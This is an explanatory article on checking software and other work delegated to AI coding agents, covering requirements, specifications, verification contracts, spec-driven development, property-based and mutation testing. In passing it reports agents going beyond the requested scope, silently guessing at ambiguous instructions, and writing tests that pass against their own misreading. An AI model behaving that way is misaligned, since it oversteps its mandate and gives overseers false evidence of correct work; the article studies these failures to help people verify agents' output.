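# How to check work delegated to AI agents with tests, review and formal proof

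## What has to be shown before delegated work is accepted

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program allows to act, for example by editing files, running commands, querying a database or moving a laboratory instrument. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how coding agents work in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding program (the harness) executes it and returns the result, and the model proposes another, until it submits the task or something stops it. People and organisations now delegate software, mathematical proofs, data analyses and actions in live systems to these agents. They then have to decide whether to accept the result, often without having watched the work.

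An agent's report that it has finished is weak grounds for accepting its work, because the report comes from the same process that may have gone wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls work "verifiable" only when evidence from outside the model's own account can settle whether it succeeded, followed the rules and had no important side effects. The agent that does the work is the builder, and the person, second agent or tool that produces the outside evidence is the verifier.

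### From request to hand-over

Software teams had fixed stages for checking each other's work long before they used agents, and agents mostly follow the same stages. A developer takes a described task, records changes in small bundles called commits, and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to inspect the changes before they enter the main version. The team then packages that version for users as a release. When an agent does the work, a person writes the request and may approve a plan. The agent writes code, runs tests, and fixes the code until the tests pass. It then opens a pull request for someone to accept or send back.

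Ferris and Bonilla followed one such workflow over six months. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and support for clinical notes. She described each feature and approved the approach, and an agent built it. The changes then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. Next, she tried the feature herself on a private copy of the system. Nothing reached production without her explicit approval, and the agents could not touch production data. She delegated nearly everything before that final approval, including most of the technical review.

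That arrangement is a response to agents writing code faster than people can read it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The economists attribute the drop from 180% to 30% to the stages that people still perform, including review. Their data don't separate review from the other stages, though, and a release can be delayed for reasons unrelated to checking.

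Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton that covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, while completed tasks rose by 13.7%, an estimate the economists call borderline. Reports of bugs per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers at these firms seem to have kept their standard, but approval took longer. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, which helps explain why hiring does not quickly clear the review queue. Woodruff cautions that these firms all pay for engineering analytics, so they are probably more disciplined than most.

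Elsewhere, reviewers may not hold to this standard. Reading a change, working out what it should do and running the right tests take far more effort than clicking "approve", and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats shallow review as the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

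*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that independent agents take over review, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. Bhati (2026) points out in *Beyond Code Generation* that if one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. Bhati also concedes that having a person read every line would limit the agents' output to human reading speed. The dispute is hard to settle while checking is treated as a single activity, because some questions about delegated work are matters of logic and others are matters of fact about the world.

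### Two claims inside "it works"

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on formal methods for software, separated what a customer wants from the instructions for building a machine and the facts that connect the two. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine, meaning a computer with its program, from the environment in which it is installed. A lift customer's wish that the car come when a passenger presses the button is about the environment. The machine can only switch a motor and read buttons and sensors, so the instructions for building it must be limited to events at its boundary with the environment. Facts about the lift have to supply the rest, for instance that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds when the motor runs upwards.

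Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply the scheme to software that agents produce. It has four parts:

- R, the requirement: what the person who delegates the work actually wants, whether or not anyone has written it down.
- S, the specification: the written statement of what the work must do.
- W, the assumptions about the environment in which the work will run.
- P, the program that the builder delivers.

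Two things then need showing:

P ⊨ S

S ∧ W ⊨ R

The first line means that the program satisfies its specification. The second means that the specification and the assumptions about the environment together guarantee the requirement. (Jackson writes E where Sion and April write W.) Jackson insists that R follow from the other two without any further knowledge of the environment, so any fact the argument relies on has to appear in W, where somebody can challenge it.

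In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) works through Jackson's example of reverse thrust on aircraft. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the requirement, R, is that it should be available when the plane is moving on the runway and at no other time. The control software cannot sense whether the plane is moving on the runway, but it can sense pulses from the wheels, so the specification, S, is to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel pulses are on. The assumptions about the world, W, are that the pulses are on exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. R follows from S and W together.

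The second assumption is false. In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and the flight computer did not register the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway, crashed and caught fire, and two people died. Several factors contributed to the accident, and Easterbrook's version of the control logic is a simplification, but in that version the software satisfied S, and the deduction from S and W to R was valid. Testing the program on every possible combination of pulses would have found nothing wrong.

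Easterbrook notes that many writers, and a 1998 IEEE standard, don't separate R from S and treat the requirements as whatever the specification document contains. This may do little harm with a human developer, who can ask what the customer meant and often knows the business, but it does more harm with an agent that starts from the written request and guesses at anything the request omits.

### Four gaps between intent and production

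Sion and April use the same letters to show where delegated work can go wrong. The examples below are adapted from theirs, which is about a service that stores documents and takes payments.

| Gap | Lies between | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R and S | S lets users read only their own documents and is silent about administrators | A decision by the person who delegates |
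| Conformance | S and P | S forbids double payment, but a retry after a timeout charges the customer twice | Checking P against S |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and S | The visible tests submit each payment once, so the faulty program passes | Tests that the builder never sees |
| Model | W and production | Retries reach two copies of the service at once, which the test environment does not reproduce | Evidence from the running system |

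Checking against the specification can close only the conformance gap. The evaluation gap arises because visible tests, which the builder can run, cover a small part of S, so a builder that works until they pass may leave much of S unmet. Sion and April measure this gap as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests, which come from the same specification but which the builder cannot access. Hidden tests help because the builder cannot adjust its work to them, but any mistake in S carries over to them.

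A verifier can expose part of the requirement gap by listing where S is ambiguous or contradicts itself, but it cannot resolve those points. Even careful wording leaves some. Easterbrook, for example, writes that the aircraft's reverse thrust should be enabled "only when the aircraft is moving on the runway". A reverser that never engages would literally comply, but no pilot would accept it, and a human engineer would know that without being told. Easterbrook distinguishes verification from validation, which compares the stated problem with the real one, and considers validation subjective by nature because people can disagree about what the real need is.

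The model gap usually shows up late. The same program can meet its requirement in one place and fail it in another, because where it runs determines such things as whether customers share passwords or whether two servers handle the same request at the same moment. Easterbrook's example is a door lock that works well in an office but fails in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. Sion and April leave this gap to monitoring after release, when an incident that contradicts W becomes a new guarantee to check or a new question for the person in charge.

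### Informal and formal verification

Evidence about the conformance gap can be informal or formal. Informal verification relies on samples and judgement. Tests sample the possible inputs, a reviewer reads the code and forms an opinion, and an operator clicks through a page to see whether it works. This is informal because it generalizes from the cases examined to all the others. It can still be careful, and a machine can do much of it.

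Tests usually cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. A procedure that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Testers concentrate on boundaries and on places where programs tend to break, which makes their samples far more useful than their size suggests, but most inputs remain untested.

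Formal verification is a proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a formal specification for every input the specification covers. A formal specification is written in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, so that a computer can work with it. The proof reasons from the text of the program and the rules of its language, much as an algebraic proof covers all numbers without trying any, and a separate tool checks each step. The proof guarantees nothing about inputs that the specification excludes, and a proof about a model applies to the real program only as far as the model matches it.

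The second claim, that S and W guarantee R, can also be proved formally if someone writes all three precisely enough. Easterbrook observes that this is hard and perhaps expensive, and that people usually do this step by hand, if they do it at all. Jackson's account suggests that the difficulty arises because requirements very often concern events that people can dispute, such as whether one car has hit another in a traffic incident. Specifications concern events like keystrokes, which are unambiguous because engineers designed the keyboard to make them so. Even a formal proof of the second claim would not show that W is true, because the proof assumes W.

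### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, called an oracle. The oracle may be an expected value someone wrote down, an older program to compare with, a general rule or a person looking at the screen. The oracle problem is that a reliable oracle is often hard to find. If a program computes something nobody knew beforehand, there may be no answer to compare with, and if S is vague, two competent people may judge the same output differently.

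Agents add a version of this problem because the builder often supplies the oracle as well as the code. If the builder misreads S, it can write both the program and the tests' expected outputs to match the misreading, so every test passes even though the program does not satisfy S. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests an AI writes along with its code no longer count as independent evidence, because the user must also check whether the tests capture the intent, which shifts the user's work rather than reducing it.

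An oracle can also correctly check the wrong thing. On the healthcare platform, several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but none established that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out missing checks. In the worst case, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly launched an automatic repair, which disrupted the service. The operator began deliberately recreating failures to see whether the checks caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. These examples come from one operator and one system, but the faults are ordinary, and each of the first three made the system appear to be working until someone asked what the check had observed.

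Formal verification removes the need to judge outputs one at a time, because a proof shows that the specification holds for every input. The difficulty is then getting the specification right. If it is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong property for every input.

The task "return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers" has all of these parts. That sentence is the whole of R. The word "non-empty" belongs to W because it is a promise about the environment. Callers will never pass the program an empty list, so nobody has to decide what it should return for one. A person can judge the answer for any one short list at a glance, but no test suite could try every list, since there are 2^320 lists of exactly ten 32-bit integers alone. S still has to be written, and a builder given only the one-line request would have to write it or guess it.

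## Writing down what counts as correct before the agent starts

An agent that has to guess its specification usually guesses wrong when the job is large. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 programming tasks based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Given only the client's incomplete first request, the model GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test on 6 of the 100 tasks. It passed 49 when it could question a simulated client before coding, and 75 when it had the complete requirements. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 5, 39 and 71 under the same three conditions. Part of the gap arises because the tests call the software through a fixed interface, so an agent that never learned the interface can fail with a sensible program. Even so, both models could do most of this work once they knew what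 the client wanted.

### From a request to claims that can fail

Sion and April propose writing a Verification Contract before the builder starts. It adds to the specification what somebody must demonstrate before anyone accepts the work. Drawing one up takes four steps:

1. Split the request into requirements and number them, so that a test or a decision can point to one.
2. Under each requirement, write claims that could turn out to be false.
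3. Under each claim, name the evidence that would support it, including the technique and how much of it is enough.
4. List the questions that the request leaves open, without answering them.

The second step rules out much of what agents write when asked for requirements. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) asked Amazon's coding tool Kiro to fix a small bug, and one of the requirements it wrote was that a function should "handle edge cases gracefully", which no test result could contradict.

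The fourth step is harder because omissions are not visible in the text. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a written statement can differ from what people want, and the list can serve as a checklist. The statement may omit something, such as the need for a data store's values to survive a crash. It may be ambiguous, as when "prioritize VIP traffic" means different things to the network team and the billing team. Two demands may conflict, such as a strict speed target and encryption of every request. The need may also change after someone has written it down. Agents tend not to raise such points unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents deal with ambiguous instructions, uses the term "silent failure" for an agent that picks a likely meaning and codes it without comment. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" a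 dataset may delete every row with a missing value. Silent failure was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn.

A contract should also state what the agent must leave alone. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which a coding agent went outside the request in 17.1% of runs without a scope statement, and in none when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope.

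### A payment that must not happen twice

If a payment service charges a customer but its reply gets lost, the customer's app has no record of whether the payment went through, so it sends the request again. The usual safeguard against a double charge is an idempotency key, a label that the app creates for each payment and repeats on every retry. If the service has already processed a payment with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of charging the customer again.

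Sion and April include the requirement "retrying a payment never creates a second transaction" in a sample contract but do not break it down. The breakdown below follows their format, and its third claim comes from a payment service they built for their experiments.

| Claim | What would show it false | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|
| A valid payment sent any number of times with one key leaves exactly one transaction | Request, timeout, retry, two transactions on record | Property-based tests, which generate many sequences of requests, timeouts and retries and check the rule on each |
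| A retry returns the result of the first request | The app receives a second receipt number | The same sequences, comparing the replies |
| A key belongs to the user, not to one login session | A customer logs in again after the timeout, retries and pays twice | Retries from a new session, plus a deliberately planted fault that ties keys to the session, which the tests must catch |
| Two users who happen to send the same key both pay | The second user's payment disappears | Sequences with two users and one key |
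| Retries that reach two copies of the service at the same moment leave one transaction | Both copies take the money | A test with several copies running together |

The first claim says "exactly one" because a service that never took any payment would satisfy the original wording.

Several questions remain open. Is an empty key valid? If the same key arrives with a different amount, is that a retry, an error or a new payment? If the bank refused the first attempt, should the service contact the bank again on a retry or repeat the refusal? How long must the service store a key? Sion and April deliberately left the empty-key case unspecified in their payment service, and some of their verifiers found the gap from the specification alone.

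The last row of the table concerns replicas, the identical copies of a service that share its traffic. If replica A looks up a key and finds nothing, and replica B looks up the same key before A has recorded the payment, B also finds nothing and both charge the customer. A test environment with a single copy cannot produce that order of events. The sample report that accompanies Sion and April's contract therefore lists concurrent retries across replicas under "not verified", which a pass rate alone would not show. It separately lists an ordinary double charge that the tests found and that blocks the release. After the builder fixes that double charge, a person still has to decide whether to test with several replicas, require the shared database to refuse a second record with the same user and key, or accept the risk.

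The sample contract and report are illustrations. Sion and April gave verifiers the specification directly in their experiments, so they did not measure whether contracts lead to better decisions.

### Who drafts it and who approves it

In Sion and April's scheme, an agent may draft the contract, but it works on the verifier's side, not the builder's. A person must approve the draft, because approving it means judging that its claims capture what is wanted. Sion and April expect approval to stay manageable, since the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, while the code can grow much faster.

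Drafts by agents need checking. Abdo and Brom ran nine projects, from a Fortran program to books, through a workflow in which an agent wrote each planning document, a second agent checked it against a fixed list of defects, and a person approved it. In the four projects whose review reports survive, the first review found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. The reviewer was an agent and the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those defects would have caused trouble later.

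People's attention is limited, so it matters which questions reach them. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a team at the software company Salesforce whose agents at first sent nearly every question to an engineer, including which command ran the tests. The team then separated lookups, which an agent can answer from the code or its history, from judgements, which it cannot. On one feature, a control for unlinking part of a screen from its data, the only question that reached a person was whether unlinking should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear everything. That contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft, so the criteria and tests changed before coding continued. This is the company's own account of one feature, but the distinction is easy to apply.

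People should settle the contract before any code exists so the builder cannot shape the claims to fit what it has built. A claim can change later if someone learns something new, but the change should be visible and a person should approve it.

### What each form of specification leaves unsaid

The retry requirement can take several forms:

| Form | The requirement in that form | Cost to write | What it leaves unsaid |
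|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction" | Low | What counts as a retry |
| Examples | Pay £20 with key K, lose the reply, send again: one transaction | Low for each, but it takes many | Every case not listed |
| General rules for tests | For any generated sequence, one transaction per user and key | Moderate: someone has to find the rule | Whatever the rule fails to mention, and inputs the generator never produces |
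| Types and contracts in code | The payment function accepts only requests with a non-empty key and promises one recorded transaction when it finishes | Higher: the language or its tools must support it | Usually, how separate calls and machines interact |
| Formal statement | The formula below | Highest | Anything outside the formal model |

In a formal statement, let T be the set of recorded transactions. Then in every state the service can reach, for every user u and key k:

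|{t ∈ T : user(t) = u ∧ key(t) = k}| ≤ 1

The formula allows at most one transaction with that user and key. It also covers simultaneous retries, provided the model of the service includes more than one replica. A service that never takes a payment would satisfy the formula too, so a second statement has to require that the first payment is taken.

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of a general rule, a test that a sorting function returns its numbers in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, because the rule does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A complete formal specification is stricter, but according to the article, one for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, and does not cover databases and caches.

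Teams can write one requirement in several forms. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a banking service where a transfer must apply at most once per key. The specification first states this in prose. A design document then makes the key an input to the transfer operation. Finally, a named rule for the method requires it to return the earlier result, without moving money, if the key has already been applied. Reviewers can cite the rule by name. For most delegated work, prose with a few well-chosen examples is probably enough, and the forms that take more work make sense for requirements like this one, where a mistake costs customers money.

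### Spec-driven development in practice

Since 2025 many programmers have adopted a version of this procedure called spec-driven development, in which they write a specification, usually with an agent's help, before an agent writes the code. Böckeler distinguishes three levels. A team may use the specification for only one task, keep it and update it as the feature changes, or treat it as the real source and never edit the code by hand. In Kiro, the user works through separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit adds a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change.

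Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all first added in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active projects. Agents drafted most specifications, and most people who used spec-driven development tools, rather than building them, read the drafts only in part or had another agent review them. This weakens the main safeguard, because people decide what the system should do when they read the specification. The researchers advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce the rest.

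Specifications also go out of date. If a specification sets sessions to expire after 30 minutes and a later code change makes it 60, a check can detect the mismatch but not which value is right. In the active projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, although renaming a file hides its earlier history.

Some users find the paperwork excessive. Kiro turned Böckeler's small bug into 16 acceptance criteria, and Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits. One team that Agarwal and colleagues quote took about twice as long as with direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). The team could not show that the code was better. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with a specification, but they could not separate this effect from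 improvements in the models.

The most direct of the few controlled comparisons, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), asked agents to rebuild 200 command-line programs from their documentation and a working copy that the agents could run but not read. In one arm, a single agent explored and coded as it liked. In the other, one agent only explored and wrote a specification, and a second agent coded from it. With the separate specification step, the average share of hidden tests passed rose from 59.0% to 65.1% for GPT-5.5, and by 3 to 7 percentage points for three other models. More computing time alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the single agents stopped on their own with most of their allowance unused. However, agents could settle any question about behaviour by running the working copy, so the experiment tests careful investigation but not the harder job of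 finding out what a person wants.

The InfoQ article reports smaller experiments. On its banking service, a weak model scored 45% when it wrote a specification and then coded from it in a fresh step, against 23.8% when it did both in one prompt or wrote only code. With four runs, that difference could be chance. On simple functions, asking for a specification first raised the score from 59% to 92%, but asking the model to think about edge cases without a specification raised it to 95%, so the benefit on easy tasks seems to come from thinking first. Five human reviewers found about half the faults in the banking code with or without the specification. With it, they took 48 minutes instead of 27, but could tie 81% of their findings to a particular rule.

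*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) measured a gain of 0.15 on a five-point scale, but the gain came from adding checks against the existing code to a workflow that was already spec-driven. Together, these results support finding out what is missing before coding starts much more strongly than they support using any particular set of documents.

### When everything agrees with a misreading

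Suppose the builder takes "retry" to mean a second request within the same login session. It stores keys by session and writes tests that log in once, send the payment twice and check that only one transaction results. A reviewing agent reads the builder's summary and confirms that the code matches. The tests and review both pass, but a customer whose app logs in again after a timeout pays twice. Pandey opens with the same pattern, and Agarwal and colleagues warn of it when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests.

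Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for short exercises, left out the easiest faults, and had models write tests. The tests exposed about 25% of the faults when written without the faulty code, but only 14% when written after it. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Most of the models were small and the faults were deliberately hard, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. Still, the difference is a good reason to write tests before code.

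An early error can also survive when the documentation is clear. One agent in the study by Chen and colleagues correctly read that a function for making number sequences takes three whole numbers. About 50 turns later it wrote a version that accepted anything, and it revised that part of the program five times without returning to the documentation. The function failed 25 of its 43 hidden tests, which came from the original program and so did not contain the mistake.

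A quick precaution is to ask the agent about the required behaviour before it writes any code, with questions such as "If the customer logs in again and retries, how many transactions will there be?" Li and colleagues put 512 such questions to nine models, in runs kept separate from the coding. When a model answered correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered wrongly. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct code, because for 6% to 8% of the requirements, the model explained the behaviour correctly and then failed to build it.

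## Putting automatic checks into the agent's loop

An agent can understand a requirement and still implement it incorrectly. Automatic checks in the agent's loop catch many of these mistakes while it is still working, because each failure goes back to the agent as text. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a tool that runs model-written code through such a loop, orders its checks in a typical way. The model repairs compilation errors, then failures of the tests that came with the task, then warnings about the source code, then failures of tests it wrote itself. Finally, the tool plants small faults in the program to see whether the model's own tests detect them. The quick checks come first because they take seconds and the slower ones need a program that runs.

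### Compilers, types and static analysis

A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Many of these rules concern types, which determine what kind of value each variable can hold. Python has no such compiler, but a separate type checker such as mypy does a similar job. When the check fails, the agent receives the location and kind of the error, so it rarely has to guess what went wrong. The check usually catches calls to functions that don't exist, a common mistake in model-written code.

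Types catch more mistakes when they are designed carefully. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (Khachaturov, 2026) gives the example of a network connection stored as two yes-or-no values, "connected" and "connecting". An agent could write code that sets both to yes, which is contradictory. If the type allows only one of three values (disconnected, connecting or connected), nobody can write code that puts the connection in both states at once.

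A compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together, but the program may still compute the wrong thing. For example, a function meant to return the largest integer in a list has the right type even if it always returns the first one.

Static analysis also examines code without running it. Analyzers such as Semgrep and Bandit search for patterns that often cause trouble, and each alert gives the agent a line, a rule and a message. Teams can add their own rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines with Codex, the company's coding agent, and wrote none of the code by hand. The team's custom rules restrict which parts of the program may depend on which others, and the error messages include instructions for fixing each violation.

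Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how much alerts help. In one method, an analyzer ran after each line the model completed. If it raised an alert, the surrounding program deleted the code from that line onwards and added the alert to the prompt. On tasks selected because analyzers tend to flag their solutions, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. On a second set of tasks, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the absence of an alert was very weak evidence that a program was secure.

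Alerts can also be wrong for the task. In a third set, the specification required a web server to accept connections on every network address, which one rule treats as risky. The models followed the rule and broke the program in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt gave the task priority. Lunghi and colleagues also found that guidance from analyzers significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge of security confirmed a significant gain in only two. An agent working to remove an analyzer's alerts will usually succeed, so a report without alerts is poor evidence that the program is secure.

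### Two example tests and a general rule

An example test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Suppose an agent writes this Python function for the task of returning the largest element of a non-empty list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

For example, one test could check that `largest([2, 5, 3])` returns 5, and another that `largest([4])` returns 4. If either fails, the agent gets the input, the expected answer and the actual answer, which is enough to trace the code by hand. If both pass, the function is right for those two lists.

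A property-based test replaces the expected values with a rule and the chosen inputs with a generator. Here the rule is that the result is in the list and no element exceeds it. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returned the first element would satisfy the first, and one that always returned an enormous number would satisfy the second. Together they allow exactly one answer for each list, so the rule fully specifies the task.

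When a generated input breaks the rule, the testing library looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, a step known as shrinking. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting function that drops any number equal to the one it is comparing against. A long random list with repeats exposes the fault, and the library, Hypothesis, shrinks the list to a minimal case such as [0, 0], so the agent can quickly see that the function mishandles duplicates.

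The table shows how the tests for `largest` do against three small faults planted in the function.

| Planted fault | Test on [2, 5, 3] | Test on [4] | Property-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x < best`, so the function returns the smallest element | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it on any list whose elements are not all equal |
| `best = xs[0]` becomes `best = 0` | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it when every element is negative: [-3, -1] gives 0, which is not in the list |
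| `for x in xs` becomes `for x in xs[:-1]`, which skips the last element | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it when the largest element comes last and appears only once: [1, 2] gives 1 |

The example tests miss two of the three faults because neither list is all negative and neither has several elements with the largest one last. The rule covers both cases without anyone having to think of them, provided the generator produces such lists.

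### What a thousand passes establish

Suppose a fault shows on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be after n passes, set that probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A thousand passes in a row therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, and 200 show that it is at most about 1.5%. Some fields need a much lower failure rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10^-5. Showing that by random testing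 would take about 300,000 passes in a row.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the inputs came. Suppose the fault is that `best` starts at 0, and each test input is a list of ten integers, each equally likely to be negative or not. All ten are negative in one list out of 1,024, so p is about 0.1%, and a thousand lists would all pass with probability 0.38. If the generator instead chooses lengths from one to ten equally often, p rises to about 10%, because short lists are often all negative. A thousand lists would then almost certainly expose the fault. A generator that produced only positive numbers would never expose it, but the function would still fail on a list of only negative numbers, such as a week of sub-zero temperatures.

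The arithmetic also assumes that the oracle is right and that all n tests ran on the final version of the program, since any test that passed before the agent's last edit was run on a different program.

Poor generators are a common weakness in agents' tests. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger them, and asked agents to test the libraries against rules found in the documentation. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs on average. In a sample of the misses across models, 31% occurred because the test filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% because the generator's range of values did not include those inputs. Each test ran on 200 inputs, but running more would not have exposed these bugs.

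The wording of the prompt made a large difference for one model, Claude Opus 4.8. It found 39.3% of the bugs when asked only for a test that fails, usually stopping after it exposed one. It found 81.2% when told to write property-based tests for the documented rules. Nearly all of that gain remained when the prompt no longer included advice about which kinds of property to look for, so asking for tests of the whole specification seems to matter more than teaching the model how to write them.

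### Fuzzing, second programs and known relations

Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of generated inputs to make it crash. When the program crashes, the agent receives the input that caused it. Khachaturov recommends fuzzing every AI-written parser, the part of a program that reads text or files, because such parsers often assume well-formed input. To fuzz a library, you need a small program called a fuzz harness that passes the inputs to it. Researchers have also turned fuzz harnesses into theorems to prove.

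A fuzzer checks only for crashes, so nobody has to supply expected outputs and it can run for days unattended. But it can't detect a wrong answer, so a version of `largest` that always returned 7 would pass any amount of fuzzing. The correct version crashes on an empty list, which is not a fault because the specification excludes empty lists. An agent without this information may waste time "fixing" the crash by inventing a return value for empty lists.

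A differential test runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. For `largest`, the second program could sort the list and return the last element. If the results differ, the agent gets the input and both outputs, but the test doesn't show which program is wrong. Matching results are good evidence of correctness if the programs are unlikely to share a mistake. However, Sion and April point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two programs written by the same agent are probably even less independent.

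When there is no second program, testers can sometimes use a metamorphic test, which checks a known relation between outputs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which can be checked without knowing the correct value of either side. For `largest`, shuffling the list should leave the result unchanged, and adding 5 to every element should raise it by 5. A failure gives the agent two related inputs whose outputs violate the relation. A pass can be very weak evidence, however, because a function that returns the smallest element also satisfies both relations.

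Maaz and colleagues had an agent look for rules of all these kinds in 100 popular Python packages and test them. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 of the higher-scoring reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs. In one case, a random-number function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Other reports were based on mistaken rules. For example, the agent tested whether a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. A failed test can therefore mean that the rule is wrong, and an agent that changes the code without considering this may break working code.

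### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing automates what the table did for `largest`. A tool makes many altered copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of usable mutants that the tests kill. The two example tests for `largest` score one out of three, and a property-based test with a good generator scores three out of three. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), which examines how thoroughly developers test the programs around AI agents, uses two common mutation testing tools, mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for TypeScript.

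Some mutants are impossible to kill. If `x > best` becomes `x >= best`, the function sometimes replaces a number with an equal number but still returns the same answer for every list. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore excludes these equivalent mutants from the score, along with duplicates and mutants that do not compile. A person or another tool has to decide which survivors are equivalent, and this can take considerable effort on a large program.

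The agent gets the surviving mutants back as feedback. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that writes each mutant's result next to the line it changed. If no test ran the line, the agent needs a new test input. If a test ran it and the mutant still survived, the test needs a stricter check of the result. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) also uses a second agent to plant new faults where earlier ones survived.

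This feedback can greatly improve a weak set of tests. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, first ran its original tests on 1,688 mutants and killed 61.08% of them. After agents wrote more tests, aimed mainly at the mutants that had survived, the share rose to 95.97%. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, rose less, from 60.07% to 78.50%. The final mutation score is somewhat inflated because the agents wrote the new tests for those particular mutants, so fresh mutants would give a fairer figure.

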